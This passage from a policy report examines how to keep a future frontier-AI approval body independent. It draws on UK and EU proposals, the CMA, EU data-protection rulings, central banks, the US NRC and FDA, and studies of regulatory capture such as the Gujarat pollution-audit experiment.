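On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single, independent oversight body with its own statute and the power to punish wrongdoing, and would require prior approval for some systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the harms it had in mind, including sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Approving such uses requires different expertise from judging whether a frontier developer could contain a model that helps build weapons, so one regulator might need two separate staffs.

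The business committee addressed frontier AI more directly in November. It listed ten gaps in British law, including missing definitions of acceptable risk, no statutory access to models, no safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee said decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament, rather than with experts.

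That principle could support two very different laws. Parliament might let ministers set the acceptable level of risk and have an independent body apply it to each developer, which would be close to the distinction central bankers draw between goals and instruments. Parliament might instead let a minister decide each case after hearing the institute's advice. This would resemble the American arrangement of June 2026, but would be set out in statute.

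The government has not chosen between them. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to a bill. On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, which falls short of a power of approval. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. For now, the institute has no firm prospect of a statute.

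### The Competition and Markets Authority's chair

A British statute would not necessarily stop ministers from influencing the head of the body it created. An act of Parliament established the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can block mergers and order changes to whole markets, in 2013. The CMA is outside any minister's department, but ministers appoint its chair and publish a "strategic steer" stating the priorities they would like it to follow.

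In January 2025 the Labour government was pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. On 21 January it announced that Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, was stepping down less than halfway through his five-year term. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, named Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the next day that Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission and strategic direction.

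Because Bokkerink resigned, no minister had to prove that he had failed in his duties, and no court examined the reasons for his departure. Legal protection against dismissal only helps officials who are prepared to use it, and a chair in his position may reasonably conclude that staying on against the wishes of ministers who control the budget and the next round of appointments would harm the organisation.

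The statute did more to protect individual cases. At the time, small groups drawn from a panel of outside experts decided the CMA's in-depth inquiries, and the chair had no vote in them. One group was examining cloud computing, a market in which Amazon is a leading supplier. A week after ministers replaced the chair with Gurr, the group provisionally recommended that the CMA consider using its new digital powers to investigate Amazon and Microsoft.

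However, the group could only recommend that investigation. The CMA had to decide whether to begin one, and ministers had just changed who led its board. Ministers could therefore influence which cases the CMA took up, though they couldn't dictate the result of a case already under way. In May 2025 the government also issued a new steer asking the CMA to put growth and investment first. It is hard to say how much these steps altered the CMA's decisions, because it had already announced in November 2024 that it would review its approach to merger remedies, the conditions on which it lets companies combine.

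An AI approver could copy the separation between the chair and the people who decide cases. A panel with fixed terms would rule on each protocol, while a politically appointed chair managed the staff and budget. This separation would work better for approval than for competition inquiries, because developers would have to bring every protocol to the panel and the chair could not avoid a case by declining to open it. The law would need to give the panel a deadline and its own testers, or the chair could delay a decision by withholding staff. Reynolds, who runs the business department again under Burnham and is responsible for AI investment, would have an interest in who chaired such a body.

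### The European AI Office

The European Union has given a public body more power over frontier AI than Britain has. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

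Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must send the Commission their safety frameworks, but they don't need its approval before releasing a model. The Commission has to find a fault and act on it, whereas an approver could wait until the developer had justified the release.

The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission's department for digital policy rather than a separate agency. That department also promotes European AI by funding research and supporting large computing centres. The AI Act gives the office no board, no fixed term for its head and no separate legal personality. Formally, the office looks much like the UK institute, except that its parent institution has strong powers.

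The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members must be independent under the EU treaties and may not take instructions from any government. A French president or German chancellor therefore cannot dismiss the head of the office or order a lenient decision. This matters because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models during negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, when France and Germany both had domestic developers to protect.

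Commissioners are still politicians, and one commissioner's priorities can interfere with another's case. In September 2025 the Commission was ready to fine Google over its advertising business while also dealing with American tariffs. According to press reports, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the decision. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. An order to withdraw an American AI model would raise the same conflict between enforcement and trade policy, and a delay of even a few weeks could leave a dangerous model on sale.

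The AI Act provides one outside check, a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel makes it harder for the Commission to quietly ignore a risk, but the commissioners still decide how to respond.

### What "complete independence" requires

The AI Act sets stricter independence rules for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires each member state to name authorities to apply the parts of the Act that the Commission doesn't enforce, such as most of the rules on high-risk uses. These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them enough money and skilled staff. But the article sets no terms of office or rules on removal. It also leaves open whether a minister may give an authority general instructions, as long as the authority treats companies fairly.

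European data protection law is much more demanding. It requires authorities to act with "complete independence", a phrase the Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) in 2010. The German states had placed the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data under government oversight. Germany argued that the authorities needed to be independent only of the companies, and that oversight by an elected government kept them within the law and gave them democratic legitimacy.

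The Court rejected this and held that the authorities must be free from any external influence, direct or indirect, including the state's. The Commission had to show only a risk of political influence, not that a government had ever interfered in a case, because an authority might decide cases the way it thought its superiors wanted. The judges also noted that a state government might favour companies that were important to the local economy. Both concerns would apply to a ministry that approved AI protocols.

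On democracy, the Court answered that an authority independent of ministers can still be accountable to Parliament. A legislature could define the authority's powers and require regular reports, and courts could review its decisions. Parliament or the government could also appoint its leaders. This concession is important because a government that appoints sympathetic people may have little need to instruct them.

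*Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), decided in 2012, was one of two later cases that took the standard further. The law already protected the Austrian authority's members from instructions, but the Court still found against Austria, partly because the authority's office staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery and the chancellor had an unlimited right to information about its work. The UK institute would fail on at least the first point, because its staff belong to the department that serves the prime minister. The ruling doesn't bind the institute, since Britain has left the EU and the institute has no power over anyone's rights, but a British statute would have to correct this weakness.

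These judgments don't automatically govern AI regulators within the EU either. The Court was interpreting the words "complete independence", which Article 70 doesn't use. Neither the data protection rule nor Article 70 applies to the Commission's supervision of frontier models. The AI Act does apply the stricter standard to some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, by requiring governments to choose data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, to supervise them. EU lawmakers used that standard where the state itself would use the AI system, but not where the Commission would supervise the most powerful developers.

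The second case, *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), resembles Bokkerink's departure more closely. Hungary replaced its data protection office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The Court ruled that a government could reorganise the office but had to let the commissioner finish the term, because the threat of early removal could make any commissioner obedient. It gave this judgment in April 2014, more than two years after the commissioner had lost his post and months before his term would have ended.

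## Commissions and executive agencies compared in other fields

No public body yet approves AI safety protocols, so evidence on whether the law could keep such a body independent must come from other fields. Researchers have compared central banks, European regulators and US agencies to see whether bodies with more legal protection behave differently from those with less. The histories of two US bodies that approve dangerous products, a commission and an executive agency, add detail that these statistical comparisons lack.

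### Central banks and inflation

Central banks are the easiest case to study, because economists can compare a bank's legal protection with a published inflation rate. Under the theory of credible commitment, inflation should be lower where politicians have less control. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this on 16 rich countries. They scored each central bank on whether it could pursue its objectives without government interference and use its instruments freely. As Nagel recounts in *Central bank independence* (2026), countries whose banks scored higher had lower and steadier inflation, and their economic growth was no weaker. But the sample was small, and the scores were based on the law rather than on how governments behaved.

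A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was linked to lower inflation in advanced economies but not in developing countries. When they instead measured independence by how often central banks changed governors, they found a link in developing countries too. This suggests that the statutes in many of those countries had little effect on what governments did. But high inflation may also cause turnover, if governments dismiss governors because of it.

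Later studies of whether the link is causal have had mixed results. One study of more than 100 countries found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Two others split their samples into rich and poor countries, and one found an effect only in the poor countries while the other found it only in the rich ones. But a 2021 study found that in advanced economies legal reforms tended to come before falls in inflation, while falls in inflation did not predict reforms.

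Nagel concludes that central bank independence lowers inflation, though by less than the early studies implied. He is president of Germany's central bank and gave his review as a speech defending independence, so he is not a neutral source, but he also cites the unfavourable studies. He thinks legal protection works only if the bank's leaders are willing to resist pressure and the public wants stable prices.

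### Political pressure on central banks

Low inflation is only indirect evidence that politicians have left a central bank alone. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) used commercial analysts' regular country reports to track 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. She recorded for each quarter whether a government had reportedly pressured its central bank and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. About 10% of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser monetary policy. Banks with strong legal protection also faced it frequently.

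An earlier version of the study, with data to the start of 2019, found that 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once. Overall, Binder found no correlation between pressure and legal independence, although in poorer countries legal independence was associated with slightly less pressure. Inflation was higher where there was more pressure, regardless of the bank's legal independence. Governments in democracies with more checks and balances interfered less.

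These results suggest that a statute doesn't stop politicians from trying to influence an approver, but they don't show that it is useless once politicians try. Weak legal protection may produce fewer reports of pressure, because a finance minister who can instruct the governor has no need to complain in public. The analysts who wrote the reports would also have missed anything said in private.

Governments can avoid open conflict with a central bank by choosing its governor carefully. Nagel cites a recent study by Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues, which found that central banks' legal independence has grown since 1980 while appointments have become more political. It also found that political appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation.

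Markets react badly to political pressure on central banks, which gives those banks a defence that an AI approver would probably lack. Two economists at Nagel's bank studied President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve after he returned to office in 2025, and found that when the pressure rose, share prices and the dollar fell and gold rose. A president who pressures the Federal Reserve can therefore see the financial damage within hours. If a president pressured an AI approver to clear a popular model, share prices might well rise.

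### Regulators in Western Europe

Regulators that decide cases about individual companies more closely resemble a body that would approve AI safety protocols. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) compares such regulators across 17 countries and seven sectors, including energy, medicines and food safety. Its index uses the text of each regulator's statute to score the regulator's formal independence.

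A high score doesn't guarantee independence in practice. Martino Maggetti examined regulators in ten of these countries in 2007 and found that formal independence was not an important influence on it. Older agencies, members of European networks of regulators, and agencies in countries with many veto players (parties or institutions that must agree before a government can act) were more independent of politicians. Maggetti measured independence in practice in detail, which is hard to do for many agencies, so he had few cases to generalise from.

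Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a cruder measure on a larger sample. They collected the terms of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 countries. For each regulator, they calculated the turnover rate of chief executives and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. They treated frequent changes, especially after elections, as signs of political control.

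The study found that formal independence mattered, but only modestly. When formal independence rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between two regulators, independence in practice rose by a little over 0.2 on the study's scale. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it by about 0.5. The Greek financial regulator scored almost 2.25 below its German counterpart. By the study's estimates, moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would close less than half of that gap.

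An obedient chief executive can stay for many years and look independent on this measure. Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 chief executives who served for 12 years or more and found little sign that they had been subservient. The result for formal independence is also fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when they counted changes within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six.

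In the collected examples, governments rarely dismissed a chief executive outright, and most of those who fell out with ministers resigned first. More often, the government waited for a renewable term to end and chose someone else, which a rule against dismissal does not prevent. In Portugal, for instance, the head of the competition authority lost his post after arguing with ministers over his aggressive treatment of former state-owned utilities.

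### The selection problem

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because legislatures don't grant legal independence at random. The countries that choose it may differ in other ways that keep politicians from interfering. In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen made this criticism of the central bank studies, arguing that banks and investors who dislike inflation press both for an independent central bank and for low inflation. If so, legal independence could accompany low inflation without causing it.

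An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that in ten countries politicians respect regulators and interfere with 10% of them, and that in ten others they interfere with 60%. Eight of the respectful countries and two of the others pass independence laws, which have no effect. The average rate of interference is then (8 × 10% + 2 × 60%) ÷ 10 = 20% in the countries with laws and (2 × 10% + 8 × 60%) ÷ 10 = 50% in those without. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that the laws had prevented more than half of the interference.

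The bias can also run the other way, making statutes look less effective than they are. A country where ministers would be ashamed to interfere with a regulator may see no need for a law against it, while a country with a history of interference may write a strict one. Hanretty and Koop found a simple correlation of only 0.03 between regulators' formal independence and their independence in practice. The effect of formal independence appeared once they controlled for the rule of law and the number of veto players, as one would expect if some of the strongest statutes were in countries where politicians were more inclined to interfere.

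Statistical controls account only for differences that researchers can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how embarrassed a minister would be to overrule a regulator. The estimates for European regulators therefore suggest that a statute probably helps somewhat, but that copying the German statute would not by itself make another country's regulator as independent as Germany's.

### US commissions and presidents

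Comparing agencies within one country avoids differences in national law and custom, but Congress still chooses which agencies to insulate. In *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, Devins and Lewis (2008) note that Congress tends to create commissions when it distrusts the sitting president. In the early 1970s, President Nixon wanted a consumer safety agency inside a cabinet department, but Democrats in Congress worried about his ties to business and made it a commission. Commissions may therefore face more pressure than executive agencies from the start, so finding that presidents influence both doesn't prove that the commission form is worthless.

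Presidents influence commissions. In the 1980s Terry Moe showed that the National Labor Relations Board's decisions shifted with the president in office. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies, including both commissions and executive agencies, through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political control, and appointments had a stronger effect than budgets, legislation or reorganisation. But the study covers only one change of president, which was unusually sharp.

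Studies of this kind can show that an agency responds to politics, but they offer little evidence on whether its design makes a difference. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, point out that a single agency's structure rarely changes, and that nobody can say whether a clean air rule is more "political" than a merger decision. They therefore compared how different agencies distribute federal money, a task many agencies share. Congressional districts received about 5% more from an average agency when a member of the president's party represented them. The advantage grew by nearly seven percentage points when the share of political appointees among an agency's senior officials rose by 22 points. There was no significant advantage in the most insulated agencies.

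Other features of agency design mostly made no clear difference, but the data included only four commissions, so Berry and Gersen draw no firm conclusion about commissions. Spending is also a poor proxy for safety approval because a grant, unlike a licence, can be divided among districts. The result still suggests that the statute governing an approval body should limit how many senior staff a president can appoint, as well as protect its leaders.

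How long a commission can resist a president's control depends partly on when its members leave. Devins and Lewis followed 12 commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. A president who replaced one from the other party needed 13 to 14 months, on average, to get a majority of fellow party members. Across all presidents, appointing an absolute majority of a commission's members took an average of 26 months. The earlier calculation for a five-member commission with seven-year terms gave 34 to 50 months. Real commissions turned over faster partly because their terms were often shorter and many members left early.

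A party majority matters because members tend to vote with their party. *Partisan Balance with Bite* quotes an unpublished 2007 study which found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted votes, even after controlling for the appointing president's party. Members from the party opposing the president therefore provide some resistance until they are outnumbered. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months to get party majorities, longer than the historical average, mainly because the Senate took longer to confirm nominees.

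Fifteen years later, Devins and Lewis were much more critical of commissions in *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023). They surveyed senior federal officials in 2014 and 2020, asking how much influence various people had over policy in their agencies, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Officials in executive agencies rated the White House's influence at 2.93 in 2014 and 3.05 in 2020, while those in independent agencies rated it at 1.82 and 2.19. But both groups rated political appointees' influence equally high, which suggests that presidents control commissions through the people they appoint. Only 24% of those approached took part in the first survey and 11% in the second, and the answers record perceptions of influence rather than decisions.

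Devins and Lewis conclude that Congress should stop using the commission design for new programmes. Their figures support a less drastic view for a body that approves individual cases. A president who has to work through appointees can change a commission's general policy but may find it harder to get one company approved quickly. Commissions and executive agencies differ in direct White House influence by about one point on a four-point scale, which is a large gap, and a favoured developer would want the White House to intervene directly. However, the commissions kept some of this difference at a time when the law protected their members from dismissal, and it mostly no longer does.

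Subject matter affected political independence at least as much as structure did. Officials at the labour and communications commissions, which deal with issues that divide the parties, reported strong partisan disagreement or large changes of agenda after the 2016 election. Those at the communications commission reported more change than officials at the Food and Drug Administration, an executive agency. AI safety might stay technical, like accident investigation, or become a party issue, and the design of the approving body would have limited influence on which happens.

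### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is probably the closest existing model for an independent AI approver. Companies need its permission to build or operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute lets a president dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In the 2014 survey, its staff were among the highest rated of any commission's.

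On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump lawfully replaced the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Democrat Christopher Hanson, with a Republican member, David Wright. Hanson remained a commissioner, with a term that ran until 2029. On 13 June a White House official told him by email that his position was terminated. The White House did not accuse him of any of the faults that the statute lists as grounds for removal, and Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law.

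Hanson's dismissal was not reversed. The Supreme Court had already let Trump keep members of two other boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* removed most of the legal basis Hanson could have used to challenge his. The ruling concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the dissent named the NRC among the commissions the ruling might affect.

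Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had signed an executive order on reactor licensing. It limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on whether existing ones could keep running to 12 months, and it capped the fees the NRC could charge. Trump also told the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits, and cut its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum.

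The White House could review the new rules before the NRC issued them. Presidents had exempted commissions from such review for decades, until Trump ended the exemption by another order in February 2025. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that does these reviews, defends the change in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*. She argues that the analysis behind commissions' rules has tended to be less rigorous because nobody outside checked it. This is a reasonable case for reviewing general rules, including an AI approver's standards, but it doesn't support White House review of one company's licence.

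The administration had reason to be impatient with the NRC. It complained in the order that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and Congress had already passed a bipartisan law in 2024 to speed the NRC up. Because of that law, the effect of the 2025 order is hard to isolate. The NRC approved a new reactor design from NuScale on 29 May 2025, only six days after the order, so its staff must have finished nearly all the work beforehand.

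The permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming is better evidence of change. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the originally planned 27, and the commission authorised construction in March 2026. Faster work may reflect better management rather than lower standards, and neither approval shows that a political official reversed a safety finding. The administration mostly changed the timetable, the commission's membership and the rules for later staff findings.

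Fear of dismissal may have influenced the NRC more than any of these changes, but it leaves little evidence. The two remaining Democrats told senators in September 2025 that they could lose their jobs at any time. According to press reports, a representative of the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders that they would be expected to rubber-stamp reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested. The administration also began authorising some test reactors through the Energy Department, outside the NRC's licensing process. A president could bypass an AI approver in the same way by letting developers seek clearance from another agency.

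### The Plan B decisions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has none of the NRC's formal protections. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary can overrule it, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Drug companies need the FDA's approval before selling a new medicine, yet for long periods politicians have left those decisions to its scientists.

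Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, is the best-documented exception. In 2003 its maker applied to sell it without a prescription. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, and its own reviewers agreed. In May 2004 a senior official rejected the application anyway, citing a lack of evidence about younger teenagers. Congress's auditors later found that this was the only one of 67 such applications over a decade that the FDA had refused after its advisers recommended approval. They also found that the directors who would normally have signed the decision had disagreed with it.

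The company applied again with an age limit, and the commissioner, Lester Crawford, postponed a decision in August 2005. Susan Wood, who ran the agency's office of women's health, resigned in protest. Two Democratic senators then blocked the confirmation of Crawford's successor until the agency made a decision. In August 2006 it allowed women aged 18 and over to buy the drug without a prescription.

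Federal judge Edward Korman ruled in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009) that political pressure, including from the White House, had influenced the FDA's handling of the drug. He ordered the agency to extend access to 17-year-olds and to reconsider the remaining limits. When the FDA was ready to remove them in 2011, President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA before. In April 2013 Korman found that her decision too was political and lacked scientific support, and he ordered the agency to remove the age limit. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in June.

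Politicians of both parties delayed the decision by about ten years. The episode supports the case for courts, since the final decision followed the science. But the politicians had refused an approval, and courts are better placed to correct that kind of decision.

### The vaccine guidance of 2020

In the autumn of 2020, the FDA was under pressure to approve a Covid vaccine quickly because President Trump wanted one before the election on 3 November. FDA officials drafted guidance asking manufacturers for safety data on half of their trial participants for at least two months after the final dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, delayed the guidance by refusing to clear it for publication.

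On 6 October the officials instead put the two-month standard in briefing papers for a public meeting of their vaccine advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump complained on Twitter that the guidance was a political attack on him. Pfizer waited until it had the data and applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December. The intervention had delayed the guidance by about two weeks but had not changed the standard.

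The agency had unusual support from companies it regulated. In September the chief executives of nine vaccine companies had publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials showed their vaccines were safe and effective. They knew that many people would refuse a vaccine if its approval seemed political. Peter Marks, the agency's head of vaccines, had also told reporters that he would resign if the government pushed through an unproven vaccine. His resignation just before an election would have hurt the president more than a delay.

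### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

These defences proved much weaker after January 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary, and in March officials gave Marks the choice of resigning or being fired. He resigned, accusing Kennedy in his letter of wanting support for misinformation. Kennedy's department could now choose his successor, so it did not need to overrule Marks on any particular vaccine.

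The agency then missed its target date for a decision on Novavax's Covid vaccine, and the press reported that a political appointee had intervened. In May the agency approved the vaccine only for people aged 65 and over and younger people with a health condition that put them at risk. Vinay Prasad, who replaced Marks, applied similar limits to other Covid vaccines, and agency memos released that summer showed that he had overruled staff reviewers. Although the disagreement was now public, nobody with the power to restore the reviewers' recommendation did so.

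Prasad's own position soon proved insecure. In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy after several patients died. Patients' families and conservative activists protested. Ten days later the agency let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, and Prasad left the next day, reportedly under pressure from the White House. He returned within two weeks. It is unclear whether politics influenced the decision to resume shipments, because the agency said that the latest death it had investigated was unrelated to the drug.

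In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine, saying the company had compared the vaccine with the wrong existing one. Moderna published the refusal and pointed out that FDA staff had earlier accepted its trial design. About a week later the agency agreed to review an amended application. Moderna, a large company with written evidence of the agency's earlier advice, got a refusal reversed much faster than the women who sued over Plan B.

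The administration also found a way to offer favours. In 2025 the FDA introduced a voucher scheme that promises a decision within one or two months on drugs that serve national priorities, including lower prices. Two makers of weight-loss drugs received vouchers in November when they agreed with the White House to cut prices. Lower prices are a legitimate goal, but they have no bearing on whether a drug is safe. If an AI approver offered similarly fast decisions, it could reward a developer for doing almost anything the president wanted.

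### Protection without removal rules

Written scientific records protected the independence of FDA reviewers most consistently. Reviewers must set out their reasoning, so the auditors and Judge Korman could compare it with the explanation that political officials gave later. If the agency has to publish the record, officials must overrule the staff openly, but the record can't stop an official who is willing to do that, as Prasad was. The US AI institute's testers could write equally careful reports, but the White House has been able to keep such reports from the public.

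Advisory committees helped for a similar reason. Their vote on Plan B gave outsiders a standard for judging the refusal, and FDA officials used their 2020 meeting to publish the guidance. But an agency can often choose not to consult them, and the 2025 nuclear order shows how a president can shrink a committee's role. A statute for an AI approver would need to specify which decisions must go to outside experts and require the approver to publish the experts' advice.

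The FDA's reputation protected it in 2020 because vaccine makers relied on a strict regulator to reassure frightened customers. AI developers might value an approver's endorsement in the same way if hospitals and banks refused to buy unapproved models. Customers currently buy frontier models without such approval, so developers have less reason to defend a strict approver against a president who offers leniency.

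Threats of resignation work only against politicians who would rather keep the official. Marks's threat was powerful in 2020 because Trump needed the public to trust the vaccine, but it had no force in 2025, when Kennedy wanted him gone. Richard Pazdur, a widely respected cancer specialist who took over the FDA's drug centre in November 2025, announced his retirement after three weeks, and his departure did not end the voucher programme. Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political give-and-take has mattered more than statutory design or the law on removal. The FDA's experience mostly fits this argument, since its legal position hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while its political superiors became much more willing to accept the consequences of overruling it.

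## Evidence on industry influence over approvers

When politicians overruled the FDA's reviewers, outsiders could compare the final decision with recorded votes and memos. A company's influence over an approver may leave no such record, because the official may have come to see the case as the company does. Researchers therefore look for industry influence in patterns across many decisions, and their best studies concern pollution audits and patents.

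### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each company in a small industry but costs each voter very little, so only the companies organise. Stigler thought that industries preferred protection from new rivals to subsidies, which newcomers would share. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

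A captured AI approver could therefore either pass weak protocols or demand tests that only the largest developers could afford. A large developer could support such tests while sounding public-spirited.

Stigler didn't explain in much detail how a company wins over an official. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later models that do, many of which involve a legislature, an agency and a company. The agency can learn things about the company that the legislature can't, such as how dangerous its product is. A developer that expects a refusal could therefore gain by offering an assessor a bribe or the prospect of a job to overlook a bad test result. A company can also use threats or supply information selectively.

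Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of drug approval, and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift. A lenient decision isn't enough by itself, since the approver might have been right, mistaken, or obeying a president. Carpenter and Moss conclude that the older, more extreme diagnoses lack compelling evidence and that capture varies in degree. Even an admiring ProMarket essay on Stigler lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article.

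By this standard, nobody has shown that AI developers captured the US release decisions of 2026, although several executives had access to the officials involved. The first step would be especially hard because people disagree about how much safety the public interest requires.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep assessors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured the pollution from the plant's pipes and chimneys.

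*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and some firms audited plants in both groups.

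Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit, a little under $1,000, from a common pool. Plants in the other group reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

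In the group that kept the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly on the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

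Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

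Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds preliminary results from a second trial, which raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The report attributes this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty.

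### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies worked much as Gujarat's auditors did under the old rules, with far larger consequences. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate securities built from mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

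Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose. Three agencies dominated the market, so limited competition doesn't by itself make an assessor independent.

In 2010 Congress came close to adopting part of the Gujarat remedy. The Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new securities, but the final law replaced it with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never introduced the scheme. Wilf-Townsend warns that capture will also occur while legislators design a regime for AI auditors, and the fate of Franken's amendment suggests how it might.

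### Regulators that live on fees

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies make compulsory advance payments to a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the assessors of their systems. US drug companies already pay for the FDA's reviews under a 1992 law. The fee for an application is due whatever the FDA decides, so the agency loses no money directly by refusing one.

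The industry's leverage comes from the terms attached to the fees it pays. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the companies. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the fee system did harm by rushing reviewers, even if nobody favoured a particular company.

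Dependence on one large payer is a different danger, as a case in banking illustrates. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by changing its charter. Senate investigators found that Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. The office's examiners recorded serious problems in the bank's lending for years, but their superiors did little before the bank collapsed in 2008. If five AI developers shared an approver's costs equally, each would pay 20%.

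A developer with only one possible approver would have less leverage than Washington Mutual had, which is a reason for caution about proposals for competing approvers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a single government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. It proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Competition could produce better methods, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But it would also let developers choose their assessor, as companies did when ratings and pollution audits proved unreliable for that reason.

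### A market with few developers and few assessors

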